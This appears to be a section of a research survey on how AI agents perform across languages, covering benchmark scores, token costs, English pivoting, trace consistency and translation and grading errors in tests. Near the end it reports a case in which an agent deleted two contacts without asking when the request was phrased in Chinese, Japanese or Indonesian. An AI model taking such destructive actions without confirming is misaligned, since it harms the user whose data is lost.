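*BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) covers many more languages. It adapts 699 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including the tool descriptions and databases, into 23 languages. The tasks include ordering food, planning trips, shopping and serving customers. The low-resource group consists of Belarusian, Burmese, Eastern Panjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Telugu. Hindi and Thai are in the medium-resource group, and English is in the high-resource group.

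The team ran five frontier models three times on each task. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Model | pass@1, high | pass@1, medium | pass@1, low | pass^3, high | pass^3, medium | pass^3, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 34.3 | 33.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 51.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 34.3 | 33.6 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 27.4 | 25.8 | 21.0 |
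| Qwen-3.7-Max | 45.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 32.4 | 29.5 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 43.9 | 36.8 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 21.9 |

Pass@1 was 6 to 10 points lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. Pass^3 fell by a similar proportion, which again suggests that the models could do fewer tasks but were not much less consistent on the rest. Even so, none of these large models reliably completed more than 30% of the tasks in the low-resource languages.

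The mix of failures also differed by language. A judge model sorted 1,600 failed runs on the service tasks, 400 each in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. The most common failure in all four languages was a wrong or incomplete result. Thai and Tamil had larger shares of tool-use errors and of problems with the flow of the task, especially loops that made no progress. These are shares of failed runs, so they don't show how often an agent loops in Tamil.

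The judge attributed only 3 to 5% of each model's failures directly to language, for example because an argument was in the wrong language. This probably understates the effect of language, because if an agent misreads a Tamil sentence and skips a call, the failure looks like an ordinary missing call.

### Repeated searches and switches to English

In the shopping tasks, a loop can start when a search returns nothing. The agent searches a translated catalogue, and the search ranks products by the words they share with the query. In English, 6 to 17% of searches returned nothing, depending on the model, compared with 54 to 69% in the low-resource languages. The agents responded by searching again, and they made 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tool calls as in English.

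In one Telugu task, Qwen-3.8-Max began by searching the Telugu catalogue with English phrases. It eventually put the right four products in the cart, but it took 201 tool calls, compared with 25 for the same task in English. Of its 158 searches, 126 returned no results. A test that records only success would give both runs the same score.

Agents also sometimes switched to English when writing to the user. The five models kept to the user's language in 58 to 90% of runs on the trip-planning and shopping tasks, which require long structured answers, and in at least 94% of runs on the service tasks. Among 2,000 runs with a language switch, drawn from the planning tasks and a set of general assistant tasks, 91% of the switches were to English.

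Many of these lapses were small. Kuang and colleagues read 20 of the planning answers and found that 13 had an English sentence, such as "Let me compile a travel plan now", before the plan. This sentence does not lower the task score, but a Lao speaker may not be able to read it.

Text in the wrong language is also a poor predictor of failure. Nguyen and colleagues found that it became more common later in a conversation, but the share of turns in the right language barely correlated with robustness (rank correlation 0.07).

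### Why some languages cost more tokens

A model's vocabulary of tokens is built from a sample of text. A common method starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often, until the vocabulary is full. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while a Burmese or Telugu word stays split into several. The script adds to the problem because Telugu and Hindi characters take three bytes each. So the same sentence can need far more tokens in one language than in another.

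Kuang and colleagues compared token use on the service tasks with token use on the same tasks in English. The table gives the range of this ratio across the five models, where 1 means the same as in English.

| Measure | Other high-resource languages | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns taken by the agent | 0.86–1.05 | 0.95–1.08 | 0.97–1.16 |
| Text present at the start | 1.14–1.31 | 1.23–1.53 | 1.89–2.51 |
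| Total input | 0.78–1.23 | 0.96–1.45 | 1.69–2.06 |
| Total output | 0.94–1.15 | 1.05–1.27 | 1.15–1.66 |

In the low-resource languages, the conversations were about as long as in English but used 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens. The software resends the conversation to the model at each step, and the total counts the repeated text every time, so the long instructions and tool descriptions at the start add a lot to it. Input was still 1.6 to 3.2 times as high on customer-service tasks that succeeded in both languages with equal numbers of turns and calls, so failed runs don't explain the difference. The top figure comes from only 45 pairs of runs.

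This roughly doubles the input bill for cloud service customers. On a phone, the more serious limit is the context window, the number of tokens a model can take in at once. If the starting text takes C tokens and each turn adds m, the conversation takes C + n × m tokens after n turns.

Suppose a model has a context window of 32,000 tokens. In English, the instructions and tool descriptions take 8,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000, which leaves room for 24 turns. If the same text takes twice as many tokens in the user's language, the instructions and tool descriptions take 16,000 and each turn adds 2,000, which leaves room for only 8 turns, a third as many. Keeping the instructions and tool descriptions in English would raise the limit to 12.

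When the context window is full, the software has to stop, summarise the conversation or drop part of it, and the dropped part may contain something the agent still needs. A small model may have trouble before the window is full. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models that Sinha and colleagues tested were less accurate at turn 100 than the larger ones, so longer inputs are probably harder for them.

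The ratios come from large models, and a small model's vocabulary may handle a given language better or worse. A developer can easily check this by counting the tokens in a translated prompt.

### Small models on multi-step tasks

*Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2025) tested models, including several with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on buying football tickets under conditions such as "the cheapest game of my team in this city". The model can look up the user's team and balance, list games, check past league tables, find the weekday of a date and buy a ticket. The benchmark has 170 requests in each of six European languages, with local teams, cities and names.

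Almeida and colleagues ran each request three times, cubed the share of successful runs, and averaged the results across requests. They call this pass^3, but it is more lenient than the usual definition because a request solved in two of three runs scores 0.30 instead of zero.

| Model | English | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
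| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Model size made far more difference than language here. The four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did worse in English than in any of the other five languages, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.85 in English and 0.48 in Italian.

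For 15% of the requests, no game meets the conditions and the right action is to buy nothing. An agent that never bought a ticket would therefore score about 0.15, more than either of the Qwen2.5 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Some of those models' errors must have been purchases they should not have made.

All six languages in Ticket-Bench have plenty of training text, so it can't show what happens in languages with little, such as Amharic or Lao. A Japanese test suggests that plenty of training text doesn't guarantee success either. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted the same kind of customer-service tasks that Nguyen and colleagues used, including the names, addresses and currency, for *J-tau*. The table gives success rates in percent, first in English and then in Japanese, on tasks that the team did not have to repair.

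| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.1 → 27.6 | 52.5 → 5.0 | 52.0 → 33.6 |
| llm-jp-4.1-8b-thinking | 64.2 → 61.8 | 66.3 → 61.3 | 75.4 → 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.9 → 52.8 | 72.1 → 35.4 | 80.1 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.2 → 86.2 | 85.8 → 71.3 | 97.4 → 89.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.5 → 83.7 | 90.0 → 82.9 | 98.5 → 96.2 |

Qwen3.5-9B lost 30 to 37 points in Japanese, while the largest model in its family lost 2 to 10. Factors other than size also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter model from LLM-jp, a Japanese research project, trailed Qwen3.5-9B on all three types of task in English but beat it on all three in Japanese, so someone relying on the English scores would have chosen the weaker of the two for Japanese customers.

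Some of the gap may come from the simulated customer, which Yano and colleagues suspect followed its instructions less faithfully in Japanese. The agent clearly made other errors itself. Qwen3.5-4B sometimes switched languages mid-conversation, and it failed to recognise that Japanese names put the family name first.

The most direct evidence on small models in low-resource languages comes from *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on six working websites built for the study. The sites include a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal, in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. The agent reads a text version of each page and then follows a link, fills in a form, opens an address or gives its answer. It has 30 or 40 actions to finish each task. Each language has the same 450 text tasks, and the table shows the percentage that each model completed.

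| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 28.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.1 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | 84.9 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 79.1 |

The two smallest models failed most tasks even in English, so their scores could not fall much further in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B is more informative. It chose functions about as well in Hindi as in English in the single-call test by Kulkarni and colleagues, but its task success rate here was 12 percentage points lower in Hindi. Errors compounding across steps could explain much of that gap. If every task took ten independent steps, a drop in reliability from 91.4% to 88.5% per step would lower task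 success from 40.9% to 29.3%. The Amharic result would require a much larger drop, to about 76% per step.

The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were only four points apart in English, but in Amharic Gemma completed more than four times as many tasks as Llama. Gemma nearly matched GPT-OSS 20B in Amharic, despite trailing it by 19 points in English. The open models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so current small models would probably score higher.

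Monjur and colleagues describe one case in which an agent shopping in Bengali found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter, so it picked an item that cost too much. In English, the agent had set the filter and completed the same task. As with the skipped phone repairs, the agent missed one step in an otherwise sensible run.

The team then added a cookie notice and an advertisement that the agent had to close. Language now mattered less than the choice of model, at least for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the strongest one. Its completion rate fell to 11% in English and 18% in Hindi, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 34% and 25% of tasks. In Amharic, Llama had completed almost no tasks even without the interruptions, and with them it completed 2 of 450.

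## Whether an agent takes the same steps in every language

An agent's trace is the sequence of tool calls it makes during a task. As with the Telugu shopping run, the trace can differ greatly between languages even when the result is the same. In another of the shopping tasks by Kuang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a particular parka. In English, a search for "Himalayan" found it at once, and the task took 25 calls. In Belarusian, the agent kept rewording its query and found the parka on call 102 of 121.

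### Why the route matters when the answer is right

The longer trace takes more time and money, and it could also exceed a limit based on the English run. If a developer limited each task to 50 calls, twice what the English run needed, the Belarusian run would stop long before it found the parka. Developers also write permissions and approval rules with an expected sequence of actions in mind, and an auditor who knows only the English traces can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar trace shows a fault.

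An agent that takes different steps in another language can also fail in different ways. If it translates a Hindi request before acting on it, a translation error can ruin the task, and testing in English won't reveal that error. The order of the steps matters too, because, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, different sequences fail differently when interrupted. If an agent crashes after issuing a refund but before cancelling the order, the customer has both the money and the goods, whereas if it cancels first and then crashes, the customer has neither.

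Some differences in the steps an agent takes are harmless or even desirable. An agent that orders food in Madrid for a Hindi speaker should translate the note to the kitchen into Spanish. But a developer needs to know how much the steps change between languages before deciding whether the change is a problem.

### How the Microsoft study compared routes

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, compared the traces of 8 models in 41 languages. It collected 2.38 million runs on 5,776 tasks from six tests. Five tests adapt public collections, such as reading questions and short problems about cause and effect. The sixth is a synthetic set of 100 longer tasks in planning, retrieval and calculation. Not every test exists in every language.

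The prompt offered five tools, called Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish. It told the model to write a thought and then an action at each step. To compare two traces A and B, the team used

S = 2M / (length of A + length of B)

where M is the number of calls in the stretches that match. If the English trace is Search, Finish and the Hindi one is Translate, Search, Finish, then M is 2 and S is 4/5, or 0.8.

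That 0.8 alone doesn't show that the language changed the steps, because a model may take different steps when it gets the same request twice. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models the same 19 English tasks ten times each. On a similar scale, where 1 means identical sequences of tools, the runs averaged 0.87. When two runs differed, they first differed within the first two steps 60% of the time.

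Much of this variation comes from sampling, the partly random choice of each token. Developers can turn sampling off with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains that some variation remains even then, because rounding and differences in hardware can change the result.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran each task twice in each language. Let W be the average similarity between two runs in the same language, and C the average similarity between runs in different languages. Then

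policy retention = C / W

This is the share of a model's own consistency that remains when the language changes. The table shows results with greedy decoding for the four larger models that reliably followed the format.

| Model | Same language (W) | Different languages (C) | Policy retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.906 | 0.675 | 72.8% |
| Sarvam-M (24 billion) | 0.863 | 0.618 | 70.8% |
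| Qwen3-235B | 0.679 | 0.490 | 73.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.901 | 0.642 | 70.9% |

For Llama-4-Maverick, 0.642 / 0.901 is about 71.3%. The published 70.9% is lower because it weights every pair of runs equally, while the W and C columns weight every test equally.

Qwen3-235B shows why the baseline is needed. Of the four models, it has the lowest similarity across languages, but it also repeats itself the least within one language, and its retention is the highest. Without the baseline, it would look like the model that language affects most.

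### Four larger models at 71 to 73%

The four models differ in size, design and training, yet they all retain 71 to 73% of their within-language consistency when the language changes. In all 24 combinations of model and test, runs were more alike within a language than across languages.

The figure applies only to greedy decoding. With a moderate amount of sampling, retention rose to between 79 and 92%, but only because the models repeated themselves less consistently, which lowered W from 0.84 to 0.70. Average C stayed at about 0.60, so the routes in different languages became no more alike. Sampling therefore makes the effect of language look smaller, and comparing two models' retention means little unless both used the same setting.

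The 71 to 73% average covers every pair of languages in each test, such as Hindi and Thai, and only 82 of the 809 combinations of test and language pair include English. The share of an agent's English behaviour that stays the same in Hindi could therefore be higher or lower.

### How empty, short and unrelated traces raise the score

If a model writes no readable call, its trace is empty, and two empty traces count as identical. GPT-OSS-120B got some of the study's highest raw similarity scores this way, largely because the parser could not read its calls. Mukherjee and colleagues dropped every pair with an empty trace and reported the number of empty traces separately.

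Short traces also tend to score higher, since they have fewer places to differ. When the team compared two conditions, it corrected for this by giving traces of each length the same weight in both. It also tested the effect of length directly by telling two models how many actions to take.

| Instruction | Gemma-3-27B retention | Qwen3-235B retention |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 actions | 76.9% | 80.8% |
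| At least 5 actions | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| At least 8 actions | 81.3% | 73.9% |

Changing one line of the prompt moved retention by 6 or 7 points, up for one model and down for the other. The four models in the main result differ by only 2.6 points, so their similarity may depend partly on the prompt and the tasks. There is little reason to expect retention of 71 to 73% from an agent with other tools.

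The largest correction is for chance. With only five tools and mostly short traces, two runs on unrelated tasks will often look alike. To find out how much, the team shuffled the traces within each language so that each one was paired with the wrong task. The average similarity was still 0.56. If c is this chance level, the corrected retention is

(C − c) / (W − c)

With the four models' averages, that gives (0.606 − 0.561) / (0.837 − 0.561), or about 16%. The team's own calculation, which corrects each test separately, gives 15 to 18%.

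Many tasks within a test call for the same routine, such as translating a passage and then answering, and a good agent should follow that routine every time. The uncorrected figure of 71 to 73% includes agreement on this shared routine. The corrected figure leaves it out, because shuffling counts it as chance, and so covers only the steps that depend on the particular task. Most of those steps change with the language.

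### Two usable small models

Mukherjee and colleagues also ran three small models with greedy decoding. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B come from the same families as two of the larger models, and Aya-Expanse-8B had extra training for multilingual use. The team measured chance separately for each test, so the next table averages the retention of individual tests, and its uncorrected figures differ slightly from those above.

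| Model | Average trace length | Retention, uncorrected | Retention, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four larger models | 3.5 to 5.7 calls | 71.3–74.2% | 14.6–17.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.4 calls | 65.4% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.0 calls | 73.5% | 10.9% |

Before the correction, Qwen3-8B looks like the larger models and Gemma-3-4B looks worse, but the correction reverses their positions. Qwen3-8B's traces were so short that even two from unrelated tasks had a similarity score of 0.67. On one reading test, the score was 0.947 for unrelated tasks and 0.950 for the same task in different languages. The model took nearly the same steps whatever the question was, and the uncorrected score counted this as consistency between languages.

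When every pair of runs has equal weight, as in the main result, Gemma-3-4B retains 62.6%, which is below the larger models' range, and Qwen3-8B retains 80.2%, which is above it. The team hypothesizes that the regular pattern breaks down below roughly 10 billion parameters. The evidence for this depends on the measure, since Gemma-3-4B is back inside the range after the correction for chance.

The team left Aya-Expanse-8B out of the comparison because it produced no readable trace in 31% of its runs overall, and in more than 80% on two of the tests. The study's findings on how small models' steps change are therefore based on two models, both from 2025. That is too few to tell whether small models in general are less consistent across languages than large ones. Anyone deploying a small model would have to run the same tasks at least twice in each language and compare the traces.

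### The English pivot

Many of the traces include a translation step. In all five repurposed tests, the larger models that followed the format used Translate more than any other tool. Their written reasoning was about 99% ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation), even when the task was in Hindi. An agent's habit of translating a non-English task into English and then working in English is called the English pivot.

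The language a model uses internally probably depends on its training data. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes earlier work in which Llama models, trained mostly on English, passed through English internally when translating French into Chinese. Models trained heavily on Japanese defaulted to Japanese. Reasoning in English often helps, because models generally reason better in it. But *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that it also introduces translation errors that a model would probably have avoided by reasoning in the language of the question.

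The Microsoft prompt also encouraged the pivot. Its instructions were in English, it forbade answering without tools, and its Translate tool worked only into English. A model given a reading question in Hindi and those five tools has few other sensible first steps.

In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B an optional translation tool, which it rarely used in low-resource languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Its rate of tool use was 7.3% on maths problems and 1.4% on multiple-choice questions, although it got only 30% of the maths problems and 49% of the multiple-choice questions right. It may still have translated some problems in its reasoning. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) reports that current open reasoning models write their reasoning overwhelmingly in English, whatever the language of the question. The absence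 of a Translate call is therefore poor evidence that the agent worked in the user's language.

### Removing and requiring translation

To test whether going through English affects an agent's route, Mukherjee and colleagues changed the prompt to either remove Translate from the list of tools or require it as the first step of every non-English task. If going through English keeps routes similar, removing Translate should make traces in different languages less alike, and requiring it should make them more alike. The table shows how many of the six tests matched each prediction after the correction for length.

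| Model | Non-English runs that normally open with Translate | Less alike when removed | More alike when required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 42.8% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.6% | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81.3% | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.3% | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The team tested Gemma and Qwen first. The results suggested that requiring translation helps mainly when a model doesn't already translate most of the time. The team then picked Llama-4-Maverick, which usually translates, and Sarvam-M, which often doesn't, and wrote down its predictions before running them. Both predictions were correct, as the last column shows. This makes the explanation more convincing than one fitted only to existing results.

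Requiring translation did not consistently make the models' traces more alike. Sarvam-M changed its behaviour the most when the prompt required translation, but the similarity of its traces rose by only about 0.015, compared with 0.066 for Gemma, possibly because it followed the requirement in only 81% of runs, while the other models did so in about 99%. On the synthetic tasks, requiring translation made all four models' traces less alike.

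Removing Translate had no clear effect on Sarvam-M. The team attributes this to Sarvam-M's lower reliance on the tool, which is reasonable but rests on four models. The models also used other tools as substitutes. Without Translate, Qwen3-235B used Summarize for 54% of its calls, up from 20%. Since the agent can summarise a Hindi passage in English, removing Translate may not have stopped it from working through English.

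Llama-4-Maverick's results also depend on how the team corrected for trace length. Removing Translate shortened its traces from 4.1 to 3.1 calls and raised raw similarity from 0.648 to 0.704. When the team matched the lengths, similarity fell by 0.051 under one method and rose by 0.012 under the other. The count of four tests out of six includes only those on which the two methods agreed. Each condition ran only once, so very small differences could be noise.

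The team also told Gemma-3-27B and Sarvam-M to write their thoughts in the language of the task. When that language used a non-Latin script, the models wrote a thought in that script in fewer than 1% of runs. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the language of the reasoning affects the steps an agent takes, but it showed that an instruction in the prompt may not be enough to change that language. Further training might change it, and *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* describes training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason in languages including French and Swahili. Without such training, a developer should expect reasoning logs in English, which suits an English-speaking auditor but not a user who wants to check the agent's work in Hindi.

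None of the small models took part in these experiments.

### Routes with tools that run

The tools in the Microsoft study were symbolic: the software recorded each call but never executed it. A model that called Search received no results, so it could not respond to an empty page by trying another query, as the Belarusian shopping agent did. The study therefore measures only the steps a model chooses before it sees any results. Real results could make those steps more or less similar across languages.

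In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose tool calls ran on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. They translated the tasks and the phone's contents into ten languages and closely examined the tool calls of three large models. GPT-5.4 made 22% more calls in other languages than in English, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi-2.6 made slightly fewer on average.

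All three used a larger share of their calls to look things up and a smaller share to change something, for example by sending a message.

| Model | Calls that change something, English | Calls that change something, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 28.1% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 29.3% | 28.0% |

These shifts are small, but they affect the calls that matter most for permissions. Failures in which the agent made the wrong number of calls, which can mean a duplicate email or a missing calendar entry, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points outside English. Machine translation may have caused some of these failures by changing the task.

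There is even less evidence on whether small models take the same steps in every language. Caciolai and colleagues compared model sizes but left out versions with fewer than 9 billion parameters because the software running the agents couldn't reliably get tool calls from them.

### Similar routes and right answers

Within one language, an agent that calls the same tools in the same order on each run is more likely to be right. In Yagubyan's test, the combinations of model and task with the most consistent tool sequences were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. How consistently the models filled in the arguments did not predict success, perhaps because many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitalization.

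The link is weaker across languages. On the four tests for which Mukherjee and colleagues had answer keys, higher similarity between languages correlated moderately with higher accuracy (about 0.38) among the models that followed the format. The relationship was reversed in a quarter of the combinations of model and test. Accuracy also varied widely between languages. On the test about cause and effect, Qwen3-235B answered 99% of the questions correctly in its best language and 33% in its worst.

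An agent can also score well on policy retention by doing almost nothing. On one reading test, 62% of Sarvam-M's traces consisted of a single call to Finish. An agent that always did this would score 100% before the correction for chance, no matter how many of its answers were wrong.

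## Separating model failures from test failures

Task completion scores, like consistency scores, can mislead, and they distort comparisons between languages when a test has more errors in one language than in another. Suppose an agent can complete 60% of a set of tasks in both English and Hindi, but bad translation has made a fifth of the Hindi tasks impossible. The agent will score about 0.8 × 60% = 48% in Hindi, and the 12-point gap will look like a weakness of the model.

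### Translations that break a task

An agent test consists of several files that have to agree with one another. In a shopping task, the same product appears in the user's request, the shop's database and the answer key. If a translator works on each file separately, an invented task about a desk lamp might end up like this:

| Where the name appears | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | desk lamp | डेस्क लैंप (desk lamp) |
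| Shop's database | desk lamp | टेबल लैंप (table lamp) |
| Answer key | desk lamp | मेज़ का लैंप (lamp for a table) |

All three translations of the product's name are good Hindi. But when the agent searches for the name the user gave, the search returns nothing. If the agent guesses the shop's name for it and buys the right lamp, the grader still rejects the purchase because the answer key uses a third name.

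Kuang and colleagues tested how often this happens before building their 23-language benchmark. They put 40 tasks into Chinese in three ways and counted the tasks with broken references, meaning names that didn't match or didn't point to anything. They also performed equivalent actions in Chinese and the original language and counted the tasks where the tools or the grader responded differently.

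| Method | Broken references | Different behaviour | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate each field independently | 20% (8 tasks) | 5% | 1.00× |
| Translate shared names once and reuse them | 7.5% (3 tasks) | 2.5% | 1.78× |
| Full procedure | 2.5% (1 task) | 0% | 3.35× |

In the full procedure, a coding agent first traces which text has to match and which must stay unchanged, such as function names and ID numbers. After translation, three models run the two versions side by side and report differences, and human reviewers decide which to fix.

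One broken task in 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 13%. Chinese also has far more training text than Lao or Telugu. Human experts rated samples of the finished translations in the seven high-resource languages, and GPT-5.6-Sol rated the other sixteen. The average rating out of 5 fell from 4.28 in the high-resource languages to 4.02 in the medium-resource and 3.91 in the low-resource ones. Agents' scores fell in the same order, so worse translations may account for part of their drop.

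The effect on scores can be large. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) corrects a machine-translated version of GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with tools such as web search. One question asked for a three-letter country code, and the translator had turned the answer, CUB for Cuba, into the Arabic word for a lion cub. A German chess question had the answer "Rd5", with R for rook, but German players write "Td5" because their word for rook is Turm. An agent could solve either problem and get no credit. Other errors made questions easier, including one where the translator had written the answer into the question.

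The table averages the scores of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the 165 questions. Their average on the English originals was 73.3%.

| Language | Machine translation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.9% | 49.5% |
| Hindi | 34.2% | 62.0% |
| Korean | 33.7% | 62.0% |
| Portuguese | 48.3% | 62.2% |
| German | 48.9% | 65.7% |

Correcting the errors shrank the average gap to English by about 60%, from 34 points to 13. Individual models' scores rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points, leaving gaps of 3.1 to 30.3 points. The errors had also made Arabic, Hindi and Korean look equally hard, but after the correction Arabic was 12 points behind the other two.

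Some of the improvement may come from changes other than repairs. The reviewers moved some tasks to a local setting, for example by turning an American road trip into a Korean one, and adjusted the difficulty of others. They also checked both the answers and the wording, and the answers seem to have mattered more. Gemini's result changed after correction in 67.9% of tasks whose question and answer hadn't matched, compared with 40.6% of tasks with unnatural wording. Many tasks had several problems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each repair.

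Caciolai and colleagues estimated how much of the language gap is due to the agent itself. They used simulated-phone tasks, and their translation procedure already kept shared names consistent. They had a model sort Claude Opus 4.7's failures by cause and attributed 55% of its language gap to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to the grader. Claude's gap on a single attempt was 14 points, so these shares are about 8, 5 and 1 points. Five people checked 140 of the sorting model's decisions and agreed with 128.

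A broken task fails on every run, while an agent's mistakes vary between runs, so a developer who investigates only the most consistent failures will tend to blame translation too much. If the team had looked only at tasks that Claude always solved in English and never in the other language, translation would have seemed to cause about 55% of the gap.

One of the broken tasks asked for calendar events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions mistakenly used the word for job titles. Claude searched by job title, found nothing and failed all three runs in each of those languages, though it had passed all three in English.

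Another case is harder to classify. The user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US" but has two such contacts. In English, the singular conflicts with there being two matches, and Claude asked which one to delete. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the singular, and in those languages Claude deleted both. The team counted this as a translation defect. But a Japanese speaker could easily phrase the request that way, and an agent that deletes two contacts without asking is a problem for that user, whatever the cause.

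### Output that the software cannot read

A parser has to find a call before a grader can score it. Mukherjee and colleagues used one pattern to extract every model's calls, which had to begin with the word "Action" followed by the tool's name and arguments. The pattern found no readable trace in 76.4% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs. In those runs, the model had usually named a tool, but in an ordinary sentence such as "We will use Translate."

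Measured accuracy is the share of answers the software can read multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. The team added worked examples of the format to the prompt and changed nothing else.

| Examples in the prompt | Readable answers | Right, of the readable answers | Right, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 81.3% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 75.7% | 44.2% |
| 4 | 61.2% | 74.2% | 45.4% |

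Two examples raised measured accuracy about 25-fold. The paper's abstract gives 26-fold, which matches the result with four examples. Almost all of the gain came from making answers readable. The 81.3% in the top row is a poor estimate of what the model can do because it comes from only 299 runs, which may have been unusually easy. Even with four examples, the software couldn't read more than a third of the answers.

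This artefact creates a false language gap if a model drops the format more often in some languages. But a missing trace can also be a real model failure. On the longest tasks, Qwen3-235B produced no readable trace in about a fifth of runs, mainly in low-resource Indian languages, and the team concluded that the model had failed to act.

In MASSIVE-Agents, Amazon's Nova Micro, whose size is undisclosed, tended to break the syntax by writing comments before its calls, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The benchmark's second prompt, which banned comments more firmly, raised Nova Micro's average over 52 languages from 5.53% to 25.38%. The ban may not explain the whole gain, but Kulkarni and colleagues found that translated prompts, which also reduced the comments, helped.

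The new prompt changed the apparent language gap as well. Nova Micro's English score rose from 17.9% to 49.0%, and its average in the other 51 languages rose from 5.3% to 24.9%. The gap nearly doubled, from 12.6 to 24.0 percentage points, but the average in the other languages rose from 30% to 51% of the English score. Nova Micro also went from scoring below Llama 3.1 8B to scoring more than twice as high.

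The software that runs an agent can cause similar errors. In tests by Caciolai and colleagues, Kimi-2.6 scored close to zero with one such program because the program dropped its tool calls. With another program, the model solved 66.5% of the English tasks in at least one of three runs. In the same tests, a limit of 131,000 tokens cut off up to 44% of some open models' runs in Hindi, 34% in Japanese and 20% in Chinese. The team raised the limit for the affected runs. Without that change, the models would have looked weaker in Hindi because of a limit that caused little trouble in English.

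### Scoring that is too strict or too lenient

Exact matching, which rejects "9 am" when the expected answer is "nine am", can reject even more acceptable answers in languages that change the endings of words. If a Russian speaker asks about the weather in Moscow, the city appears in the request as Москве, the form that follows "in". A model that writes the dictionary form, Москва, has arguably given the weather service a better value, but a test that requires the user's exact words marks it wrong. "Moscow" doesn't change form in English, so this mismatch can't occur with an English request.

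The results of Kulkarni and colleagues fit this explanation. With the first prompt, Nova Pro and Nova Lite had their lowest scores among the 52 languages in Polish, and Claude 3 Opus had its lowest in Hungarian. Both languages have far more training text than Amharic, but their nouns have many endings. With the second prompt, which told models to copy the user's wording, the lowest scores were in Kannada and Javanese instead. This evidence is only suggestive, because the second prompt differed in other ways too and the team didn't test inflection separately.

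Lenient matching has the opposite problem of accepting calls that would fail. A grader that compares meanings would accept न्यूयॉर्क (New York) in a call to a weather service that recognizes only English names, even though the call would find nothing. Mukherjee and colleagues accepted an answer to a reading question if it contained the reference text, and they never executed the calls, so a high accuracy score in their study doesn't show that the calls would have worked.

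Running the call and checking the result avoids both problems, as long as the grader accepts every correct way of doing the task. The phone test also checks how many changes the agent made. In one task, an agent created an event without one of the guests, then deleted it and created it again correctly. The final calendar was right, but the agent failed because it had made too many changes. Caciolai and colleagues counted such cases as agent errors, so their 55% estimate is probably somewhat too high.

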